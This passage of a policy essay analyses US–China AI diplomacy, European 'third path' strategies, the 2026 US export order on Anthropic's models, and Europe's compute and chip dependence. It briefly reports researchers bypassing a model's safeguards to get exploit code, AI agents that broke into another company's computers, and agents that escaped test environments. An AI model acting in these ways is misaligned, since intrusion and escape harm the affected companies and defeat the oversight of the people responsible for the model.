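- the two governments agree on less when their leaders talk more about winning;
- they avoid measures that would cost either of them speed;
- officials who reject a measure give the rival as their reason;
- new restrictions on the rival's technology disrupt the talks.

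The first prediction has held up poorly. Biden's government said less about winning than Trump's and required safety reports from American companies, yet its talks with China stopped after one round. Trump wrote in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, yet under him the two countries revived the talks, met at three summits and, that same month, agreed on a channel for incidents. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The race framing does not prevent rivals from talking and may even encourage them to, since a government that thinks its rival is close behind has more to fear from the rival's accidents and misjudgements.

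But two presidents are a very small sample, and much else changed between their presidencies. The new talks followed a trade truce that both governments wanted to keep. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's computers, which gave officials a real incident to consider. Trump and Xi might have agreed on more if AI had not been framed as a race.

The second prediction fits everything the two countries have agreed. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, opening a channel and holding a dialogue don't delay any AI model. But distrust would lead to the same kinds of agreements. A government can join a dialogue without knowing whether its rival is honest, but it would want inspectors before accepting a limit on training, because a rival could cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The agreements alone therefore don't show whether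 the race framing or the lack of verification has kept the two countries from agreeing to such limits.

Trump's own explanation is better evidence. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as the critics predict, and he did not complain that China might cheat. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and Trump also worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy, but he at least thought the race argument would persuade people.

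Export controls have strained the relationship without ending the talks. China complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 blamed unnamed countries' export controls for destroying trust. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, but Trump and Xi still met and both called for cooperation. Five days after the summit, Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them with links to Alibaba, on its export blacklist. The controls may have done more damage to what officials could discuss. Much of the purpose of a safety dialogue is to describe what each country's labs can do, and a Chinese negotiator who suspects that the Americans want to hold China back will be slow to do that.

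The United States could require developers to test powerful models before release without having to trust Beijing, since China already requires security assessments of its own companies. Such a rule would slow development somewhat, but the difficulty of verifying China's compliance cannot explain why the United States has no such rule for its frontier models. Domestic politics explains it better. The race argument comes up constantly there, from the companies' campaign against state laws to Speaker Johnson's warning about losing America's edge.

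In his Caixin comment, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what a developer has to do before release, since an incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong. He added that the idea of an arms race, which has become policy in the United States, is an obstacle. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this idea weakens both domestic rules and international agreements. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods goes some way towards what Abiri wants, but American officials can't offer China much of an example while their own government leaves most of the testing to the companies.

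## What European leaders mean by a third path

While Washington and Beijing negotiate, many European leaders insist that the two should not settle the future of AI alone. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. He was probably thinking of the French word *fatalité*, which means something inevitable. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* that September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the EU's executive, told the European Parliament that Europe had "chosen to forge its own path".

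Politicians who disagree on much else talk of a third way. The nationalist Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025) published a collection of talks on a European "third way" between China and the United States, with a conclusion by Jordan Bardella, who leads France's National Rally. In her September speech, von der Leyen counted ultranationalists among the enemies of European unity, so she and Bardella are unlikely to agree on who should lead the effort.

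The third path covers four different policies:

- regulation based on people's rights;
- a European industry able to compete with American and Chinese companies;
- a coalition of middle powers, meaning states with influence but without the resources of the United States or China;
- mediation, in which Europeans help the two rivals agree on safety.

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants to buy an AI system that reads scans. A regulator concerned with patients' rights would ask every seller, European or American, to show that the system is safe. An industry minister would want the hospital to buy from a European company. Someone building a coalition of middle powers would want Canadian and Indian companies to compete on equal terms. A diplomat hoping to mediate between the United States and China would worry that neither government will trust Europe as a mediator if it keeps their companies out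 of its hospitals.

### Rules that start from rights

When Macron launched a national AI strategy for France in 2018, he told the magazine Wired that private companies drove American AI, while a government with different values drove Chinese AI. He argued that Europeans therefore had to help develop the technology if they wanted to keep their own preferences on privacy and freedom. According to the French Ministry of Culture, the first phase of the strategy organised the country's AI research, and a second phase began in 2022.

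The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is phasing it in. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour and treating them worse for it. Companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring must test it, document it and ensure a person can oversee it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. The reasoning is that people often can't choose which AI affects them. If every employer uses the same flawed program to sort applications, a job applicant can't escape it by applying elsewhere.

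The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, which gives Europe influence over models it did not build. An American developer that earns €2 billion a year in Europe would probably comply if doing so cost €100 million. But if the required tests would delay its next model, it could release the model in America first and in Europe some months later. The rules would then protect Europeans without slowing the development of the most advanced models. They probably have even less effect on a model that a company uses only for its own research in California.

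### Vance's reply in Paris

In February 2025 France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. Von der Leyen said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety but that this one was "focused on action" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Much of the action was investment. She promised to open Europe's public supercomputers to its best start-ups, and Macron said, "We are back in the race."

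US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the new industry. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Von der Leyen spoke immediately after him and defended the AI Act. She said AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe" (Fortune, 2025).

Vance and von der Leyen disagreed partly about the factual question of whether strict rules discourage people from using AI or reassure them. In August 2026 von der Leyen said that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to American ones. If she is right, the Act has not yet done much to discourage businesses from using AI. But many of its requirements were new or had not taken effect, and the pace of adoption doesn't show whether the rules discourage companies from building models in Europe.

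About 60 countries, including China, India and Germany, endorsed a non-binding declaration in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri had expected the American refusal, because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not among the Trump administration's priorities. The British refusal surprised her more, since Britain had hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The British government said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

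### An industry that can compete

Macron thinks Europe must become a "technological maker and not just a regulator", as Yeni Şafak's *Macron warns Europe to end 'naive' trade policies, reduce strategic dependencies* reported. In February 2026 he told European newspapers that Europe risked being "swept aside" by American and Chinese competition if it failed to invest in strategic sectors, according to ARY News' *Macron calls on Europe to invest in its strategic sectors* (2026).

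Part of the argument is that Europe is in a weak position to enforce rules on American developers if it has no alternative to their models. If the Commission ordered a dominant American developer to change its model and the developer left Europe instead, thousands of European companies might have to rebuild their software. They could switch much more easily if a comparable European model existed. On this view, a European AI industry would make the AI Act easier to enforce, even if European developers complain about the Act.

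In August 2026 Macron's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that Europe risked looking like a spectator that sends skilled workers abroad and pays a high price for imported American or Chinese AI, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, fears that concentrating too much power over AI threatens economic sovereignty and democracy, according to French Tech Journal's *France's AI Power Trio Macron, Mensch & LeCun Play the India Summit*. Governments that share his fear are likely to buy from Mistral, so he has as much to gain from this argument as American executives have from warnings about China.

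Some supporters of a European AI industry want it to develop frontier models, while others want it to build on existing models and concentrate on AI for factories and hospitals. In November 2025, according to the Council of the EU, 18 member states backed the Berlin Declaration, which called for European leadership in industrial AI and for simpler, more flexible rules. France and the Netherlands also want "targeted European action on frontier AI model development and access" (Government of the Netherlands, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue*, 2026). This means building some frontier models in Europe, though "access" leaves room for using other countries' models too.

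Simpler rules can conflict with rights. Postponing a safety requirement reduces people's protection, while removing a duplicate form does not. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook" while still praising guardrails. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) links his remark to lobbying over the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act.

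In the French journal *Politique étrangère*, Bradford (2026) calls AI the main battlefield of the rivalry between the United States and China. She writes that governments hesitate to limit technology companies' power because they see those companies as important to economic and national security. Europe might also hesitate to fine Mistral if it saw the company as vital to its independence.

### A coalition of middle powers

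In January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. In September he attended von der Leyen's speech in the European Parliament, where she proposed a new status of "associate member" for Canada, according to the Commission's summary of the *State of the Union Address 2026*.

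A country that accounts for 3% of an American developer's sales is unlikely to see safety tests the developer wants to keep private. Ten such countries account for 30%, and the developer would find it hard to refuse them all. They could also share the cost of testing models. But each country would be tempted to leave the group if Washington offered it early access to new models in return. If several accepted, the rest would lose their bargaining power.

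Macron has looked for partners beyond the Western democracies. In New Delhi he said that Europe would continue to shape the rules for AI "with our allies such as India", according to B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026). New Kerala's *Macron Urges Inclusive AI Push at India Summit, Calls for Global Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying that no country is "bound to serve only as a market" for foreign companies' models. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) summarizes the Indian hosts' similar view that the future of AI should not be decided only in Washington and Beijing.

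*Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an article published by the French research group Groupe d'études géopolitiques, goes further and proposes a "new, non-aligned movement" of governments, companies and civil society. The name recalls the Cold War, when India and many other states declined to join either bloc. It suits India better than most of Europe, because NATO's European members rely on the United States for their defence. A German chancellor who fell out with Washington over AI would have to consider how the dispute might affect American protection against Russia.

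A coalition is also hard to reconcile with industrial policy. Macron wants a "European preference", which would favour European suppliers over foreign ones. That would put Indian and Canadian AI companies at a disadvantage in their supposed partner's market. The EU could treat its partners' companies like its own, but Mistral would then face more competition for European contracts.

### Bringing the rivals together

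On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

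The G20 is a good place for mediation because the United States and China both belong to it, as do the EU, India and Canada. Trump and Xi have also accepted parts of what Burnham proposes. They have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and Xi has repeatedly asked for human control. Independent checks will be much harder to negotiate, since neither government has agreed to let outsiders inspect its AI companies. Trump rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham's announcement, although he might accept non-binding principles.

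At earlier summits, whether the United States and China both signed a declaration depended largely on its text. At Bletchley in 2023, Britain persuaded both countries to sign a declaration about severe risks. In Paris in 2025, China signed France's broader declaration, but the United States did not. A mediator who wants both signatures may have to leave out subjects that many Europeans care about, such as inclusion, or keep the commitments vague.

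Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, sees common ground with China. In China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026), he said that China and Europe both wanted to build technological capacity and become more competitive. Michel now teaches at a business school in China, and China Daily is a state newspaper. Those shared aims could also make China and Europe competitors. Safety is a better subject for a mediator, because an accident with Chinese AI could harm Europeans and an accident with European AI could harm people in China.

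A mediator also has to be credible. Suppose European developers are 12 months behind American ones, and the Americans agree to work at two-thirds of their usual speed for a year. If the Europeans keep their usual pace, they end the year only eight months behind. American negotiators could therefore suspect that a European plea for caution is really an attempt to catch up. They would have less reason to suspect this if Europe had given up competing at the frontier.

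### From alliance to pacing

Von der Leyen supported each of the four policies at some point in 2026, and a fifth for a while. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, while Europeans were worrying about losing access to Anthropic's latest models, she said that "the US and EU need to be strong partners in AI", according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026).

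She proposed that Europe and America cooperate in three areas, according to the Greek outlet To Manifesto. Their best laboratories would work together so that America and Europe could lead in using AI in healthcare and industry. They would also guard against malicious use and make sure that "our technology" powered robots and drones. Finally, they would coordinate Europe's legal safeguards with America's voluntary controls on new models. "Our technology" seems to have meant American and European technology together, which is closer to joining one side than to finding a third path. Such cooperation would give Europe its own path only if Europe had enough to offer that Washington could not dictate the terms.

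On 27 August, von der Leyen told French business leaders in Paris that AI was "an economic and technological battle". She said the old European economic model had depended on cheap imported energy, open world trade, growing access to the Chinese market and American strategic protection, and that all of these had disappeared (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* of the employers' federation MEDEF).

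Three weeks later in Strasbourg she told the European Parliament that Europeans did "not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. She thought European companies could excel at using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving cars. Her reasoning is much like Jeffrey Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

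In the same speech she took up Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier". She cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments, and said that if the people developing the technology were clear about the need to slow down, "then we should be too". Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) also reports that she promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, including on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

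But her plan was modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of the initiatives she announced, promises to bring together the main frontier labs and discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts". The companies would therefore still set the pace. Soares and Jahangir describe the guests as leading American labs. If DeepSeek and Moonshot are not invited, the meeting might help American companies slow down together, but it would not reassure them about China.

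Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but wanted "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. Sceptics in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

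Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface agreed that Europe doesn't have to win the race to build ever larger models, but said that expertise at the frontier accumulates, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. Giving up the frontier might make Europe more credible as a mediator, as in the example of the eight-month gap, but it could also leave Europeans unable to judge what American and Chinese labs tell them. A good testing institute could provide some of that ability without a European frontier model. Britain has such an institute, and its staff have tested American models before release.

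### Dublin and Paris

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. The guests included Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who fears that people will lose control of superintelligence, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026).

Most of the plans from the meeting were for industry. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted faster adoption, more investment and fewer critical dependencies. Von der Leyen spoke of seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing AI models. Macron asked for faster decisions and said that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. Costa also stressed supervision and international cooperation, but the leaders put off further discussion of these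 until February 2027.

On 2 December Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten hosted European technology leaders at the Tech Creators summit in Paris. That evening the Élysée published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), an appeal for joint action. It also announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research into "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

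The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 was about inclusive and sustainable AI, while a December 2026 text had "leadership" and "competitiveness" in its title. Some of the difference is due to the audience, since the first text was for governments from around the world and the second was for European industry. But Macron's own message was also about competing. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he asked for more public and private investment to keep up with the United States and China, and that he warned companies not to replace junior employees with language models.

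### Why opponents of a two-power race want to win it

Eight European groups joined forces at the Paris summit to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). In *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*, a report for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, González (2026) quoted the conviction that "we can win this race". This language is odd given that European leaders object to treating AI as a contest for dominance.

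European leaders who say that America and China must not decide the future alone may only want Europe to join the race as a third competitor. That would not make AI safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can make disaster more likely when the rivals fear each other's success. Europe and America are hardly rivals of that kind, and a company that makes AI for tractors is not in that race. The danger would come from a European frontier project that cut its safety tests to catch up.

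By winning the AI race, many Europeans could also mean ordinary economic competition. This would fit von der Leyen's position in September, when she wanted Europe to gain the most from AI without building the best model. If so, "win the race" is a misleading way to describe selling more industrial AI. The slogan is still useful to politicians seeking funding, because the EU is negotiating its next long-term budget and Costa expects the budget's proposed competitiveness fund to be decisive.

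The race framing also weakens Europe's own argument, because the race can't be decisive and still leave Europeans plenty of time to join it. In Paris in 2025, von der Leyen disagreed with people who said that Europe was late, because "the frontier is constantly moving", according to AI News' *Ursula von der Leyen*. If she is right, leads don't last and Europe can still catch up. But then neither America nor China can win a lasting victory, and Europe has less reason to hurry. If leads do last, Europe has probably lost already, since its developers are behind those in both countries.

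Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better reason for urgency, because companies build their products around a supplier's models and switching becomes more expensive with each year of use. Europe could have good reason to develop alternatives soon even if no country ever wins the AI race. On this argument, it needs a reliable model that companies can run without a foreign government's permission, though not necessarily the best model in the world.

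Race talk may also affect Europe's own rules, as it has affected American ones. If Europe is in a race, a company can ask for an exemption from the AI Act to help win it, just as American companies cited China when they opposed state laws. Macron said in New Delhi that Europe was not "blindly focused on regulation". That can mean cutting unnecessary paperwork, but lobbyists will also quote it to oppose useful safeguards.

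### Paris, Berlin, Brussels and London

France makes the most ambitious case for independence. Macron wants frontier models, a preference for European suppliers and common European debt, which he calls the "only way to finance a common investment". He also wants partners such as India, although they may resent a preference that excludes them.

Germany emphasizes industry. It hosted the conference that produced the Berlin Declaration, and its manufacturers have more to gain from AI that runs machines than from a European chatbot. It also cooperates with France on technological sovereignty. In a joint declaration in July 2026 (German Federal Government, 2026), the two countries agreed on joint challenges for their breakthrough innovation agencies and called quantum technologies key to sovereignty. However, German governments have long resisted common debt, so Germany may accept much of Macron's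 aim but refuse his way of paying for it.

The Commission has to find a position that 27 governments can accept, which helps to explain why von der Leyen emphasised alliance in June and pacing in September. It also enforces the AI Act while promoting the companies the Act regulates. Crider thinks the EU contradicts itself by saying it needs its own infrastructure but behaving "as if we have to advance through Big Tech".

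Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. The EU did the opposite and passed its own law first. Britain's approach avoids rules that other countries might not match, but it lets Trump or Xi delay British legislation by refusing to agree. Burnham would have a stronger case for independent checks in the G20 if British law already required them.

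## Whether Europe can act independently of both powers

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and Europeans could not use either for almost three weeks. Advocates of a third path took this as proof that Europe must rely less on American AI. Its ability to do so depends on its own chips, models, money and electricity, and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines every leading chipmaker needs.

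### What Washington ordered

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

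Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Some reports, including *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026), mention only users outside the United States. Anthropic's older models kept working.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
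|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US organisations approved by Washington |
| 1 July | The public | US organisations approved by Washington |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable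 an Export?* calls the department's reading "a considerable stretch", because users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Washington lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

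The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models. All of them, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere.

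### How Europe responded

The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Brussels then held talks with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

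Politicians who rarely agree, among them Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders, called for European AI. Attal compared the Anthropic shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

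The Commission had already published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan covers cloud computing, AI and semiconductors, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Some governments had also begun to change suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, for large-scale data processing, and that its German counterpart has changed vendors too. Both agencies had found alternative software, but finding an alternative to a frontier model is much harder.

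### What the restriction shows about dependence

The US government can cut off an ally within hours, and the ally has no say. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order restricting foreigners a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. But the order was probably not aimed at Europe. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad, 2026) cites reports that restricting foreigners was a fast and legally available way to force a broader pause.

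The order also did Europe little economic harm. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), an essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent, Anu Bradford writes that many European companies were already starting to rely on Fable 5, but they can't have got far because the model had been out for only three days. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published a week into the shutdown, pointed out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and that most European companies didn't need the best model. The damage would have been much greater if they had spent three years building hospital or factory systems around Fable 5.

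*AI Frontiers* also correctly predicted that access would return, partly because American labs need their foreign researchers and a lasting ban would stop them from developing new models. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June largely removed that obstacle by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, while everyone else had to wait. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Europeans should worry more about this letter than about the original order, because it shows how Washington could keep a model from most foreigners for years with little harm to American developers.

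OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, followed a similar pattern. Washington asked the company to limit access at first to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Companies can also delay Europeans' access without a government order. In late May Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web counted ENISA among those cut off on 12 June, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an agency official said earlier that month that it had no active access yet. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after about three months, and did not get the newer version 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay partly to the export controls and partly to months of haggling over the terms. Such a delay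 matters more for an EU agency trying to find weaknesses in Europe's power grids before attackers do than for a company using AI for routine office work.

### How much Europe has of its own

On 11 June, the day before the order, a group of investors, AI researchers and policy experts published Europe 2031, a fictional account of the continent's decline over the next five years. They put Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5%, compared with 80% for the United States. The think tank CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses the same figure for Europe. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Europe's AI data centres will be able to draw about 2 gigawatts (GW) of electricity by the end of 2026. Existing and announced projects would raise this to almost 21 GW by 2031, but Europe's share of the world's AI compute would still be between 5 and 6% because the rest of the world is building too.

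China has about 11% of the world's AI compute when measured by electricity, but only about 5% when measured by performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe therefore hosts roughly as much AI computing power as China owns. Yet several Chinese labs are close to the frontier, while Europe has one leading lab, Mistral, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose*. A lack of chips cannot fully explain this gap. Much of the capacity in Europe belongs to American cloud companies, which use it to serve American models, so European developers can't simply use it to train their own.

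Europe is just as dependent on foreign providers for ordinary cloud computing. *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* (2026), from Volt Europa, a political party that campaigns for European infrastructure, puts the foreign share at roughly 70%. That figure covers storage, email and websites as well as AI.

Europe's planned spending is modest by American standards. The EU's seven planned gigafactories are to cost about €30 billion. Meta alone expects to invest $125 billion in 2026, according to *AI Frontiers*, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In May Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month, and €30 billion would pay that rent for about two years.

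Europe 2031 calls for the continent to reach 15% of world compute by 2031. Forecasts of global spending on AI infrastructure up to that year run from $4 trillion to $8 trillion, according to Frederike in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. Paying for 15% of that would take between $600 billion and $1.2 trillion. The money for the gigafactories would cover about a twentieth of the lower sum. Von der Leyen's estimate of €500 billion comes much closer, but it is not a budget. Europe 2031 describes the €200 billion that the EU announced in Paris in 2025 as mostly repackaged public money and hoped-for private investment.

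The gigafactories also need customers. The operator of an American data centre can count on one big lab to use most of its chips, but Europe has only Mistral. Bertelsmann Stiftung therefore recommends that each gigafactory serve many smaller clients and offer them software and expert help as well as chips. That would suit a machine-tool maker adapting an existing model better than a lab training a frontier model. EFAI, the research initiative Macron announced in December, could add new methods and keep some researchers in Europe. The eight European groups that joined forces in Paris could turn research into products, but neither they nor EFAI would supply gigawatts of computing power.

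Electricity may be harder to find than money. Frederike calculates that 15% of world compute in 2031 would require data centres drawing about 55 GW. Running continuously, they would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. Europe already has high energy prices, slow planning procedures and crowded grids.

AI talent is hard to count, but governments clearly need more of it. CFG wants them to pay AI experts nearly as much as industry does. Europe 2031 adds that data-protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier models, so officials often have to regulate systems they have never tried.

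### What ASML could and could not do

The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Chipmakers need them for the most advanced AI chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 EUV machines will be in use worldwide by 2031 and treats them as one of the main limits on the growth of compute. In its scenario, ASML is Europe's last source of leverage.

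But Europe can't use ASML as quickly as Washington used its export order. Suppose chipmakers have 300 EUV machines and expect 60 more each year. If ASML stopped deliveries for a year, they would end it with 300 machines instead of 360, a sixth fewer than planned, and those 300 would still be making chips. ASML could do more immediate damage by refusing to service the machines. However, most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Europe would hurt countries it wants as partners, as well as Europeans who buy the chips.

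The United States could also retaliate. ASML makes its EUV light sources in California, and Europe needs American software, cloud services and military protection. The Netherlands would lose tax revenue and jobs from its most valuable company, while the whole EU would share the benefits of any bargain. In the fictional scenario *Europe 2031*, other member states offer little support when Washington forces the Dutch to stop selling older machines to China. Later the EU tries to use its strongest trade measure against the United States, but too few governments vote for it. Real governments have similar incentives, because each would prefer another to take the losses.

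ASML is therefore more useful as a reason for Washington to negotiate than as a weapon. An American official considering a lasting cut-off has to allow for even a small chance that Europe would respond.

### Data centres as a bargaining chip

Europe 2031 calls for public and private investment on a scale Europe has never attempted in peacetime. American companies would help build tens of gigawatts of compute in special European zones with faster permits, and in return guarantee Europe access to frontier models. The paper considers it unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models, but expects the data centres to give it bargaining power, since foreign companies and governments would "think twice" before cutting off a continent with so much of the world's compute. It also calls for looser labour laws combined with retraining and income support, more investment in robotics,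 and a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan.

Anthropic pays a competitor $15 billion a year for computing power, which is good evidence that AI companies want more of it. A company that relied on data centres in France and Norway would lobby hard against an order that cut off French and Norwegian customers.

But Anthropic opposed the June order too, and Washington issued it anyway. Frederike notes that the guarantee fails in the scenario itself, in which the United States rations AI in 2029 and halves the computing capacity that American cloud companies allocate to most of Europe. Chips are also scarce, so Europe would compete for them with Canada and Japan, the countries it wants in its coalition. To attract American companies, Europe would have to offer tax breaks, cheap electricity and looser environmental rules.

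Europe's independence depends heavily on who owns its data centres. The chips could in principle run any large model, so European owners could switch to another supplier's model if one supplier cut them off. Amazon or Microsoft would still have to obey American orders, even in data centres located in Europe. Fewer gigawatts under European ownership might give Europe more independence than 55 GW under American ownership.

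### Leaving the frontier race

The Belgian writer Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should stop competing to build the most powerful model and concentrate on using AI well. He compares frontier models to a Ferrari, which is of little use for moving people around Paris. He thinks that a more capable model isn't always correspondingly more useful, and that cheaper models, including open-weight ones, are good enough for most tasks.

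He overstates his disagreement with Europe 2031, which also doubts that Europe can compete in language models and also wants it to focus on industry. They do disagree about how much Europe would lose by using second-best models. Frederike cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that other models now match the frontier after an average of three to four months, compared with one to two years in 2023 and 2024. If that continues, a European factory loses little by using a model a few months behind the frontier. The scenario's bleak outcome requires the gap to widen again, for instance because AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

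Caudron's comparison works least well for security. A hospital that uses a slower model to write letters is slightly less efficient, but one whose attackers have a better model than its defenders may have to turn patients away. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thinks Europeans are safer without models such as Mythos because the safeguards are too weak, according to AI Frontiers. That would be true only if attackers couldn't use those models either.

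He also argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. This may be true of a military attack, but it applies less well to economic pressure, because a government can delay access, raise prices or favour some allies over others without much changing the world order.

### Choosing what to control

Bradford proposes selective sovereignty, a third path in which Europe would control some technologies and accept dependence in others. She considers total technological sovereignty an illusion, and she also rejects submission to the United States.

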